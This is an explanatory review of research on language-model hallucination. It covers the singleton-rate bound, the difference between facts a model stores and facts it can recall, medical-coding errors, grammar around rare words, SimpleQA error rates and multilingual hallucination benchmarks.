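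The tuned lens result suggests that a wrong answer is often an early guess that the model never replaced. If so, an answer that appears late is a sign that recall worked. But Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 of these wrong answers by hand, and only 53% named a wrong entity. The rest expressed uncertainty or were irrelevant. An answer such as "not clear" starts with a very common word, so the tuned lens itself could be the reason it appears early.

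Correct answers rose steeply in probability in the middle-to-late layers, and wrong answers usually did not. A simple classifier given the probability curves from both lenses told right answers from wrong ones 88% of the time in Llama2-7B-chat. Jiang and colleagues split their examples at random, so the test set could contain rewordings of facts from the training set, and the classifier may do worse on new facts.

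All of this evidence is correlational. Geva and colleagues came closest to a causal test. They gave GPT-2's attention layers the subject's vector from an earlier layer, as if fewer layers had processed the subject. This reduced the rate of successful extraction by up to 50%. Doing the same with the other words' vectors had a weaker effect.

The experiment shows that recall depends on processing the subject first. Much of the improvement came from the first layer alone, so the experiment doesn't show a steady benefit from each extra layer. Geva and colleagues found an extraction in only 68.2% of a set of correct answers. A model can evidently lose an extraction and still answer correctly, so the measure isn't an error rate.

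Removing whole layers, as Lad and colleagues did, would be more direct, but they didn't report separate results for names and function words. Adding layers may not help recall much. Gupta and colleagues cite *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, a 2025 study by Csordás, Manning and Potts, which found that deeper models tend to use the extra layers for finer adjustments, not necessarily for new kinds of computation.

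A cleaner test would be to train several models on the same text, with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. The number of parameters should be equal because parameters store the facts, and a deeper model normally has more parameters. If depth itself limits recall, the shallower models should make more mistakes than the deeper ones on names and dates, but about as many on determiners. If what a model has learned limits recall instead, the number of layers should make little difference to either kind of mistake.

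## Does rarity in the training data explain wrong facts?

Rarity explains some wrong facts, but probably not most of the factual errors that the largest recent models make about subjects with a Wikipedia page. A base model, which has had only pretraining, has to guess at facts missing from its training data. Counting the facts that appear there only once gives an estimate of how often it has to guess. In a recent test, however, the largest models had learned nearly all the Wikipedia facts tested, including those from little-read pages, but still often failed to recall them.

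In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. All three answers were valid dates in the requested format, so the model had learned the date format, which appears many times in its training data, but not Kalai's birthday.

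### Estimating how many facts a model has never seen

Suppose, as an invented example, that the training data mention birthdays 1,000 times:

| | People | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Famous people | 50 | 800 |
| People with one mention each | 200 | 200 |

The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the total number of mentions. Here it is 200/1,000, or 20%. Dividing by the number of people instead would give 200/250, or 80%. Kalai and colleagues summarise their result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong. The proof uses the share of mentions, though a reader could easily take the summary to mean a share of people.

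The singleton rate estimates the "missing mass", which Kalai and colleagues define as the probability that a new example would not be in the training sample. A mention picked at random from the 1,000 has a 20% chance of being a singleton, which means that none of the other 999 includes the same birthday. A new mention from the same source has about the same chance of being unmatched, since the only difference is that it has 1,000 earlier mentions to match instead of 999.

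The algebra is short. If pᵢ is the probability that a mention concerns fact i, then across N mentions:

expected singleton rate = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1)

Each term is the probability that a new mention concerns fact i and that none of the N − 1 earlier mentions did. The sum is therefore exactly the expected missing mass after N − 1 mentions. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the intuition that the more unique items a sample contains, the more unseen ones are likely to turn up later.

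The 200 people mentioned once are used only to estimate how often people with no mention will come up. A model could memorise all 200 birthdays perfectly and the estimate would still be 20%. So the argument is about facts that are missing from the training data, and it doesn't show that a model learns a fact badly when it sees it only once.

### From unseen facts to errors

A model that only repeated correct training data would never state a false birthday. But it would predict new text poorly, because it would assign no probability to the 20% of mentions that concern birthdays absent from that data.

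Kalai and Vempala therefore consider a calibrated model, meaning that the statements to which it gives a certain probability occur, on average, that often in real text. In the example, the model has to give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. It can't tell which date is right for an unseen person, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so about 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of the birthdays it generates will be false.

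Their proof covered models that write without a prompt. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues added questions, and counted "I don't know" as a valid answer. For any learning algorithm, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate and E is the number of wrong answers available (364 for a birthday). N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. The term 2/E lowers the bound by only 0.55 percentage points. The term with N allows for chance, and it is large unless there is a lot of data:

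| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate if sr = 20% and δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 242 points | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

For the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their share of real answers. If the total is 75% and the share is 70%, δ is 5 points and the minimum in the last row falls to 13%. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the total were too high, scaling those probabilities down would improve the model's training score, so a well-trained model should have little left to gain from scaling them.

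Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate, with 100 million examples, would be at most about 20.1%. The lower bound on the error rate therefore can't be much higher than it is.

### Why the argument spares grammar

The proof turns the language model into a judge of whether statements are valid. The judge sees an equal mix of true statements and randomly chosen false ones, and accepts those to which the model gives a probability above a threshold. With V as the largest number of valid answers to any question:

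error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/E − δ

In the birthday example, the judge rejects the true birthdays of unseen people because they look no more likely than any other date. These make up 20% of the true statements and so 10% of the whole mix. Doubling that gives 20% again. V is 2, because both the right date and "I don't know" are valid.

A judge of spelling or grammar can do much better. It can reject *Greatings* even if that mistake never appears in the data, because *Greetings* and similar words appear there often. Its error rate and the bound are both close to zero.

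A model can reliably get grammar right only if it can represent the pattern. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model makes the same prediction after each, even though the first should continue with *her mind* and the second with *his mind*. Averaged over the two sentences, it is wrong at least half the time.

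Frequency alone doesn't protect a word from error. *Her* and *his* are extremely common function words, but the right choice between them depends on an earlier word. A transformer can get them right because attention brings in information from *She* or *He* earlier in the sentence.

### Facts, not tokens

The bound doesn't include token frequency. If the training data contained 100 million birthday mentions, each of the 365 dates would appear about 274,000 times on average. Yet 20 million of those mentions could still be singletons, because the pairing of a particular person with a date can be rare even when the date is common.

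Calibration also has to apply to facts. Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models are calibrated for individual tokens but mostly write gibberish, which is rarely plausible enough to count as hallucination. The same fact can also be worded in many ways ("was born on 13 July", "celebrates his birthday on July 13th"), so the probability of one token is weak evidence of the model's confidence in the fact.

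Generating one token at a time isn't the cause either, because a model trained on whole documents would have the same statistical problem. Depth also doesn't matter, since the bound would apply equally to a calibrated model with 10 layers or 100.

### What the argument assumes

The result depends on several simplifications:

- **The facts are arbitrary.** Nothing else in the training data helps to predict them. This is reasonable for birthdays but less so for birthplaces, since a surname can suggest a country.
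- **The training data are true.** If they contain errors, the model may repeat them, which would raise the error rate.
- **Questions resemble the training data.** If users ask about more obscure people than the texts discuss, a model will meet unseen facts more often than the singleton rate suggests.
- **The model is calibrated.** Base models roughly are, but later training can change this. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, and isn't calibrated.

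Kalai and Vempala's strongest result also assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely. Without this assumption, the error term in their bound grows with the amount of training data until the bound becomes useless. *Innovation* (2026) proves that hallucinations would persist even with that much data. A model that goes beyond its training facts can spread its probability over many unseen statements, most of which are false, or concentrate it on a few, which are probably the wrong ones. Either way, it hallucinates at a rate comparable to how often it produces something new.

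The argument does not explain some well-known hallucinations. Models often invent references to books and articles. Most publications appear several times online, for example on authors' web pages and in library catalogues, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for these errors and suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. Their theory therefore allows for errors about facts that are in the training data.

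### Testing the theory on invented training sets

The facts in a commercial model's training data are hard to count, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, made training sets with controlled singleton rates. They began with a bigram model, which predicts each item from the previous one. Each of its 10,000 training statements listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the model's generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

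The result fits the theory, but some of the errors may come from the bigram model's short context rather than from unseen facts. The model predicts the year from the genre alone, so after *drama* it can produce the year of any drama in the data. The training sets were also all the same size, so those with more repetition contained fewer different films to mix up.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers (two T5 models and two GPT-2 models) on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models learned faster and hallucinated less when there were fewer singletons. This is better evidence because a transformer can use all the preceding text in the biography.

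They also tested calibration by deliberately making one model overconfident. Late in the training of T5-small, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. They think the extra repetition shifted probability towards facts the model had learned well, so the model generated uncertain ones less often.

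False statements became rarer without the model learning more facts, as the theory allows. But in the GPT-2 models, only early repetition reduced hallucinations, by 8–10%, while late repetition increased them.

### Do counts from real text predict errors?

The link between rarity and error first drew wide attention in 2023, when Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered questions less accurately if the people or things involved were rare in the training data. Mallen and colleagues also found that year that models were less accurate on rare facts. Researchers usually interpreted the errors to mean that models hadn't stored those facts.

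Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether simpler counts could predict individual errors in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*. They used two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, because the 1.3 trillion tokens of training text are public. For each question and answer, they counted how often its sequences of one to five tokens occurred in that text.

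On two sets of general knowledge questions, higher training-data counts for the question were only weakly associated with correct answers, with an AUROC of about 0.6 (guessing would give 0.5). The model's probability for its answer predicted correctness better in every dataset. When answers had to come from a supplied passage, the question's counts didn't help predict correctness.

Adding the counts to the model's probabilities helped a little. A simple decision tree's accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 77.3% to 78.1% on one set of questions and from 71.2% to 72.8% on another. It rose from 58.8% to 72.7% on a third set, but the results there varied a lot between runs.

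These counts measure how often a wording appears, which is a poor substitute for how often a fact appears. One question was which two authors wrote the *Communist Manifesto*, published on 21 February 1848. The sequence "on Feb 21" occurs about 29,000 times in the training text and "Manifesto" about 1.6 million times. Neither count measures how often the text names Marx and Engels as the authors. We would expect a weak result if fact frequency mattered and token frequency mostly didn't, but also if neither mattered much.

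### The medical-coding result

Evidence from medicine seems to count more directly against the frequency explanation. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to assign SNOMED CT codes to the medical terms in hospital discharge summaries. SNOMED CT is a standard list that gives each medical concept a number. When the models worked from memory, 11–19% of the codes they produced didn't exist in the current US edition.

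Rare concepts led to invented codes only slightly more often than common ones. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the share of invented codes was −0.0386, which is statistically significant but means that frequency accounts for about 0.15% of the variation. The correlation for the frequency of the exact wording in the notes was −0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero.

However, Born and colleagues counted concepts in 100,000 discharge summaries, not in the models' training data. Doctors often write "hypertension" but seldom put its SNOMED number beside it. To produce the right number, a model needs text that gives the condition and its number together, and how often such text appears may be only weakly related to how often doctors mention the condition. The correlation also assumes a straight-line relationship, so it could miss an effect that is strong between one and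 ten mentions but negligible between 500 and 700.

The study also tested only some of the errors. These are the results when the models received the terms to code:

| Model | Right code | Real but wrong code | Code that doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 56% | 14% |

Born and colleagues define a hallucination as a code that doesn't exist, so the correlations leave out the middle column, which is the larger group of errors for all three models. (Most of them work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system, though this has little bearing on the correlations.)

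The medical study is therefore good evidence that models can get a code wrong even when the term is common, but weak evidence about how a fact's frequency in the training data affects accuracy. Because a SNOMED code is a string of digits, the study also illustrates how common tokens can form a false answer.

### Facts that models store but can't recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model never learned from facts it failed to recall. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, 13 models and more than 4 million responses.

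One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test whether a model had stored this fact, the researchers gave the model the Wikipedia text up to Paterson's name. The model then either continued the text or answered a question about the missing name. If it was right more than half the time on either task, the researchers counted the fact as encoded.

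To test recall, they removed the surrounding text and asked the model four questions. In two, they named the band and asked for the bassist, and in the other two they did the reverse. The model had to be right more than half the time on all four.

The largest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26–34%. Smaller models lacked many more of the facts. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had failed to encode 85%, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion.

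Popularity, which Calderon and colleagues measured by page views, affected recall much more than storage. They compared the most-viewed fifth of pages with the least-viewed fifth. Their percentages for Gemini 3 Pro work out as follows:

| Per 100 facts | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded and recalled directly | 84.2 | 59.8 |
| Encoded but not recalled directly | 15.3 | 34.7 |
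| Not encoded | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The model failed on about 24 more facts per 100 from the least-viewed pages. It hadn't encoded five of those 24, so failed recall accounts for about four fifths of the difference. On this evidence, the largest models have usually stored obscure facts but have more trouble recalling them, so it is wrong to describe rare facts as poorly learned in these models.

The two tests aren't equally hard, though, which could exaggerate the contrast. A model needs to pass only one of two tasks for a fact to count as encoded, but all four questions for it to count as recalled. Suppose a model had the same chance of passing every task, independently of the others:

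| Chance of passing each task | Encoded (at least one of two) | Recalled (all four) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.8% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 99.0% | 65.6% |

If the first row described popular facts and the second obscure ones, the gap would be under one point for encoding and 16 points for recall, even though the tasks were equally difficult. Real results for the same fact are not independent, which would shrink this effect, but some of the recall gap may still come from the scoring. The Wikipedia text could also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that are hard to guess.

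Two other findings are harder to explain by scoring. Models had more trouble producing answers to reverse questions. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. But reverse questions were no harder when the models only had to pick the answer from four options, so the models seem to have stored the connection but failed to produce the answer from it.

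The other finding is that thinking, or generating intermediate text before the answer, helps models recall facts they have encoded. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, and only 5–20% of those that weren't encoded. If thinking merely helped models guess, we might expect more similar gains for both groups. It helped most with obscure facts, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for the least-viewed pages and 11.3 for the most-viewed.

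This somewhat supports the idea that recall depends on computation as well as memory, since every extra token means another pass through all the layers. But thinking also adds text that the model can use, such as the names of related people, so this isn't direct evidence for the depth explanation. Even with thinking, the largest models failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

The experiment also doesn't refute the singleton argument. Wikipedia is a standard part of training data, and other sites copy or repeat much of it, so the tested facts were probably all in the data, most of them more than once. The singleton argument is about facts that appear once or not at all, such as a birthday given only in a local obituary. Page views are also only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in the training data.

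### Do rare words damage grammar?

If rarity made everything harder, models would also make more grammatical mistakes around rare words. White and Arase (2026) tested this in *FreqBLiMP* with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "This taxonomy alters these dealerships" and "This taxonomy alters this dealerships". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

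They covered 67 grammatical patterns and made three versions of each, using common, rare or very rare nouns, verbs and adjectives. They did not control the frequency of function words. The common words occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words of ordinary text, and the very rare ones about once in 6 to 60 million words.

Rare words made whole sentences much less probable but had little effect on which sentence the models chose. In seven base models, accuracy was 75.7–78.6% with common words and 73.9–77.7% with very rare ones. The drop ranged from 0.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B to 2.6 for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

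Patterns that depend on the form of words, such as agreement between *these* and a plural noun, held up best, with a median gain of 0.4 points. A model can thus choose the right determiner for a noun it has rarely seen, because the plural ending shows which one to use.

The largest losses came where the model had to know something about a particular word. For instance, "All fitters are lauded by most laymen" is grammatical, but replacing *lauded* with *toiled* makes it ungrammatical, since nobody can toil a person. A model also has to know that *bhikkhuni* means a Buddhist nun to choose between *himself* and *herself* after it. These properties resemble arbitrary facts, because a model can't tell from the spelling of *toil* that the verb has no passive.

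Whether a word depends on a pattern or an individual fact may therefore matter more than whether it is a function word or a content word. *Herself* is a function word, but choosing it can depend on a fact about a rare noun. Most uses of *the* and *of* require no such knowledge, which would help explain why models rarely get them wrong.

The test can't show what happens with words a model has seen only once or twice. Even the rarest words tested would occur about 16,000 times in a trillion words of ordinary text, and White and Arase estimated frequency from general collections of text, not from each model's training data.

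### How often do current models get facts wrong?

Published error rates are hard to compare because they use different denominators. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues ran four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They report the share of right answers and that share minus the share of wrong ones, which is enough to calculate three different error rates:

| Model | Right | No answer | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
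|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 1% | 28% | 28% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 7% | 44% | 47% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 4% | 47% | 49% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 45% | 48% |

The published scores are rounded, so the last two columns could be off by a few points. Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest error rate by the first two definitions and the highest by the third. It answered the most questions correctly, but it nearly always gave a wrong answer to the rest instead of declining. Claude Opus 4.5 answered fewer correctly and declined a third of the questions. Kalai and colleagues didn't design the experiment as a ranking, and all four companies have since released newer models.

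AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses the third definition for its hallucination rate. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered 57% of its questions correctly, a record at the time, and had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That rate applies only to the 43% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it gave false answers to about 38% of all questions.

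These figures show that a model's error rate depends on how often it guesses as well as on what it has learned. The singleton argument applies to base models, but a released chatbot could in principle decline every question about a birthday missing from its training data. None of the figures separates rare facts from common ones, and none covers function words.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the remaining guessing to the way developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A guess at a birthday that wasn't in the training data has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on such a test it scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

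## Does the pattern hold across languages?

Models probably get content words wrong more often than function words in other languages too, although there is less evidence than for English. In a collection of answers in 14 languages, most of the hallucinated words are numbers, names and other nouns, but the published analysis combines the languages, so it doesn't show whether this is true of each one. Three studies reach different conclusions about whether models make more errors in languages with less training data. Their results differ partly because of what they counted, since the same mistake can produce very different error rates in two languages.

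### Word types in 14 languages

Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition for programs that detect hallucinations, provides human labels in 14 languages: Arabic, Basque, Catalan, Chinese, Czech, English, Farsi, Finnish, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Spanish and Swedish. Open models answered factual questions from memory. Annotators then marked the hallucinated parts of each answer, and a majority vote decided each label. The test set has about 1,900 answers, between 100 and 154 per language.

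In *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), Anschütz, Gikalo and colleagues sorted the labelled words by part of speech. Most hallucinations were in numbers, proper nouns and other nouns, the three groups that also had the highest hallucination rates in the English biographies of *HalluEntity* (2025). Their detection program also checked whether a name in the answer appeared in the question, which helped it recognise correct words. Names copied from the question therefore seem to be easy for models to get right in other languages too.

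The analysis pools all the languages, so it could miss one with a different pattern, such as a language in which verbs were the main problem. Languages with long answers also contribute more words. Two programs labelled the parts of speech, one for nine languages and the other for the remaining five. Anschütz and colleagues warn that such programs may be less accurate in some languages.

The annotators sometimes marked function words along with the rest of a false phrase. One Swedish question asked for the name of the castle ruin in Pennard, in Wales. The model answered "vid tiden för sitt största riktigt, Castle of the Dromon", and the label covers the whole phrase, including the prepositions *vid* and *för*. The Swedish part means roughly "at the time of its greatest properly", with a noun missing, so a model can evidently make grammatical and factual errors in the same answer.

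The closest substitute for separate results by language is a count of error types in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), for which annotators labeled 5,777 false passages in five languages. Relation errors, such as a wrong preposition, made up 6% of the passages in Russian and less than 3% in Arabic, Chinese, German and Turkish. Wrong entities ranged from 15% in Turkish to 31% in German. But GPT-4 had deliberately inserted these errors, so the counts mostly reflect the types it inserted. The Arabic answers that Alansari and Luqman studied are better evidence because the models made those errors themselves, and the false details were again mostly numbers and names.

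### When one word carries both content and grammar

Comparing content words with function words makes less sense in a language that has few function words. Turkish uses endings where English uses prepositions:

| | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Soyinka was born in Abeokuta in 1934 | Soyinka 1934'te Abeokuta'da doğdu |
| Words | 7 | 4 |
| Function words | 3 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate (per word) if only the town is wrong | 14% | 25% |

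The endings *-te* and *-da* both mean "in" here. A model that names the wrong town makes the same mistake in both languages, but the error rate per word is nearly twice as high in Turkish. Because Turkish uses these endings instead of prepositions, there is also no error rate for prepositions to compare it with. Finnish and Basque, both in Mu-SHROOM, use endings similarly.

The distinction may still hold for tokens. If a tokenizer separates *-da* from the name, the model predicts that ending as a separate token, much as it predicts *in*. But tokenizers don't necessarily split words where the ending begins. Labeling stems and endings separately would make the comparison fairer.

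The form of some German function words depends on the noun that follows. Suppose a model writes that a town's landmark is the bridge when it is the castle. An editor would change one word in English, but in German would also have to change the article, because *die Brücke* would become *das Schloss*. A rule that labels every word in need of correction would therefore count a false article in German but not in English, though the model made the same factual mistake.

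Irish shows how a single word can have correct grammar and wrong content. In *Synthetic Fluency*, Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025) had two versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4 and a smaller Mini model) translate two science news articles and a technical TED talk from English into Irish. The translations contained 63 invented nouns and 10 invented verbs. GPT-4 invented 0.86 words per 1,000 tokens, and the Mini model invented 2.14.

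For "we sequenced" in Irish, GPT-4 wrote *shraitheamar*. The word combines the noun *sraith*, meaning a series, with the *h* that marks the past tense and the correct ending for "we". The verb does not exist, but this would be the right form if it did. Six of the ten invented verbs followed Irish rules. The other four broke them, for instance by leaving out a consonant change that a prefix requires.

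The large share of nouns among the invented words is weaker evidence than it seems. Castilho and colleagues also saw invented adverbs and a few adjectives, but they analysed only nouns and verbs. They don't report how many nouns and verbs the translations contained, so readers can't calculate a rate for each. They chose texts full of unfamiliar terms because ordinary news had produced no invented words in a pilot test. An invented word is also a translation error rather than a false claim about the world.

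The four malformed verbs and the Swedish example suggest that models' grammar may be less reliable in some languages than in English. If so, the gap in accuracy between content and grammar could be narrower in those languages, even if content is still less accurate.

### Why raw rates mislead

Mu-SHROOM seems to offer a direct way to compare languages, because its scoring reveals how much of each answer was false. A program's score for an answer is the overlap between P, the characters it marked, and G, the characters the annotators marked:

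overlap = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

If a program marks every character, the top of the fraction is G and the bottom is the whole answer, so its average score is the average hallucinated share of an answer. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2025) lists these scores for all 14 languages. It also lists the scores for marking nothing. Marking nothing is correct only when an answer contains no hallucination, so 100% minus that score is the share of answers with at least one.

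| Language | Average hallucinated share of an answer (characters) | Answers with at least one hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 54% | 98% |
| Finnish | 49% | 100% |
| Chinese | 48% | 98% |
| French | 45% | 100% |
| English | 35% | 97% |
| Catalan | 24% | 92% |
| Farsi | 20% | 100% |
| Spanish | 19% | 91% |

The share of hallucinated characters is almost three times as high in Swedish as in Spanish, but the models and questions differ between languages, so these figures can't show which language is harder. Nor does the share follow the amount of training data, since it is higher in English than in Catalan or Farsi. The results also depend on whether we count characters or answers. Farsi has the second-lowest share of hallucinated characters of all 14 languages, yet every Farsi answer contains a hallucination.

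In every language, nearly all the answers contain an error, so the collection doesn't represent ordinary use. It was built to test detection programs, and even for that purpose the raw scores need careful interpretation. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) reports an average overlap of 0.531 for a highly ranked system, but marking every character as an error in the Swedish answers scores 0.537.

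Counting characters avoids differences between tokenizers but not between writing systems. A Chinese word is usually one or two characters long, while a year takes four digits. A wrong year therefore makes up a larger share of a Chinese answer than of a Swedish one.

### Do models make more errors in languages with less training data?

If rare facts cause errors, we might expect more errors in languages with little text to learn from, which researchers call low-resource languages. ul Islam and colleagues found no such link across 30 languages. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found much higher rates in Icelandic than in English, with German and Danish in between. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, also found more errors in low-resource languages. The three studies measured different things:

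| | ul Islam and colleagues | Thoresen and Smart | Chataigner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 30 | 4 | 19 |
| Task | long answers from memory | answers from a supplied article | biographies from memory |
| Models | 11, with up to 9 billion parameters | 5, with 0.6 to 70 billion | 6, with 7 to 72 billion |
| Checker | Llama 3 8B, trained on translated examples | small classifier, trained on errors written by GPT-5-mini | Mistral 7B, comparing claims with Wikipedia |
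| Unit | tokens | tokens and answers | claims |
| More errors with less training data? | no correlation | yes | yes |

**Thirty languages.** ul Islam and colleagues took articles from each language's Wikipedia, had GPT-4 write questions about them and collected the models' answers. A detection program then flagged hallucinated tokens. Since it makes mistakes, they corrected the count using its precision P (the share of flagged tokens that really are hallucinated) and its recall R (the share of hallucinated tokens that it flags):

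hallucination rate = (P × flagged tokens) / (R × all tokens)

For example, suppose the program flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%. About 600 of the flagged tokens are real hallucinations. Those 600 are three quarters of all the hallucinated tokens, so there should be about 800 in total, a rate of 8%.

Each model's average hallucination rate was between 7% and 12%. Sindhi, with only 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate (5.83%) and Hebrew the highest (16.81%). The rate was not correlated with a language's number of Wikipedia articles or its share of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages. Models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, so those answers had more hallucinated tokens in total but not a higher rate.

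The correction depends on accurate estimates of P and R. For 25 of the languages, these came from errors that GPT-4 had both inserted and labelled. Ul Islam and colleagues defend this by showing that human and GPT-4 labels gave similar hallucination rates in the other five languages, with a correlation of 0.83. But both sets of rates are calculated from the same count of flagged tokens, so they would tend to agree anyway. The humans also labelled errors that GPT-4 had inserted, so neither set of labels shows how well the program detects the mistakes that models make unprompted. If it misses more of those in Sindhi than in Hebrew, the rate for Sindhi is too low.

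The questions could also hide a real difference between languages. Sindhi questions came from Sindhi articles and Hebrew questions from Hebrew ones, and only from articles with enough text and edits. In a small Wikipedia, the articles that qualify may mostly cover famous subjects, which would make the questions easier, but the study doesn't test this.

Later work has sometimes misreported the result. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) cites it and another study for the claim that hallucination rates are often higher in lower-resource languages.

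In a study of Icelandic, Thoresen and Smart gave five models a Wikipedia article and a question whose answer appears word for word in the article. A classifier then labelled each token of each model's answer as supported or not.

| Models and unit | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four larger models, tokens | 1–2% | 3–5% | 7–8% | 15–20% |
| Four larger models, answers | 1–3% | 4–6% | 8–13% | 18–27% |
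| Qwen3-0.6B, tokens | 3% | 9% | 17% | 36% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, answers | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |

The languages rank in the same order for every model, whether errors are counted by token or by answer. However, this test measures whether a model sticks to a given text, which doesn't require the model to have learned the fact. A high error rate in Icelandic suggests trouble with reading or writing Icelandic, so it is little evidence about how models handle rare facts.

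Some of the difference may come from the classifier. It mislabelled about 10% of tokens in tests on Danish and German, and the published test results don't cover Icelandic. Thoresen and Smart acknowledge that the classifier may raise false alarms more often in lower-resource languages, where its training examples are noisier.

**The same people in 19 languages.** Chataigner and colleagues asked for biographies of 485 people who have a Wikipedia page in all 19 languages, so the subjects don't vary. They split each biography into claims and had Mistral 7B check them against Wikipedia, in three set-ups. These are the average percentages of supported claims, after a penalty for very short answers:

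| Language group | English prompt, English Wikipedia | Own-language prompt, English Wikipedia | Own-language prompt, own-language Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.7 | 71.8 | 70.3 |
| High-resource (such as French) | 70.2 | 69.3 | 58.5 |
| Medium-resource (such as Hindi) | 64.7 | 61.3 | 47.8 |
| Low-resource (such as Swahili) | 56.9 | 47.6 | 44.4 |

Scores are lower for languages with less training data in every set-up, but the size of the gap depends on the method. The last two columns show scores for the same kind of answer to the same prompts, checked against different references. For high-resource languages, switching from English Wikipedia to the language's own edition lowers the score by almost 11 points. Wikipedia pages in other languages may omit a true claim, and Mistral 7B may also be worse at checking claims outside English.

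Even for English, where those two columns should be nearly identical, the average number of claims per biography rises from 82 to 103. When Chataigner and colleagues scored human-written Wikipedia pages in other languages against the English ones, the pages did much worse than English Wikipedia did against itself. The method can therefore penalise text that differs from the English page but is not necessarily false.

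The comparisons with English Wikipedia are more convincing. GPT-4 translated every biography into English first, so Mistral always worked in English. Low-resource languages still scored 17 to 24 points below English. Poor translation could explain part of that gap but probably not all of it.

The comparison between languages also depends on whether errors are measured as a rate or a total. With prompts in the same language as the biography and English Wikipedia as the reference, an average biography contained 82 claims in English and 34 in a low-resource language. Multiplying by the share of unsupported claims gives roughly 23 errors per biography in English and 18 in a low-resource language, so the English biographies had more errors but a lower error rate.

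Models probably do make factual errors more often in low-resource languages when the subject is the same. Of the three studies, only Chataigner and colleagues' keeps the subjects fixed while also testing recall from memory. The result from ul Islam and colleagues is a good reason to doubt that the amount of text in a language alone determines the error rate. None of the three studies tested the leading commercial models, so the size of the gap in those models is uncertain.

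### How splitting words changes the rates

Tokenizers usually split words into more pieces, called tokens, in languages that were less common in the text used to build them. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) counted the tokens for about 70 words, most of them everyday ones such as *water* and *brother*. Llama 3.1 70B used an average of 1.39 tokens per word in English and 2.12 in German. Mixtral 8x22B used 1.31 in English and 3.52 in Mandarin. Aya 23, which Cohere trained on 23 languages, used only 1.47 in Mandarin.

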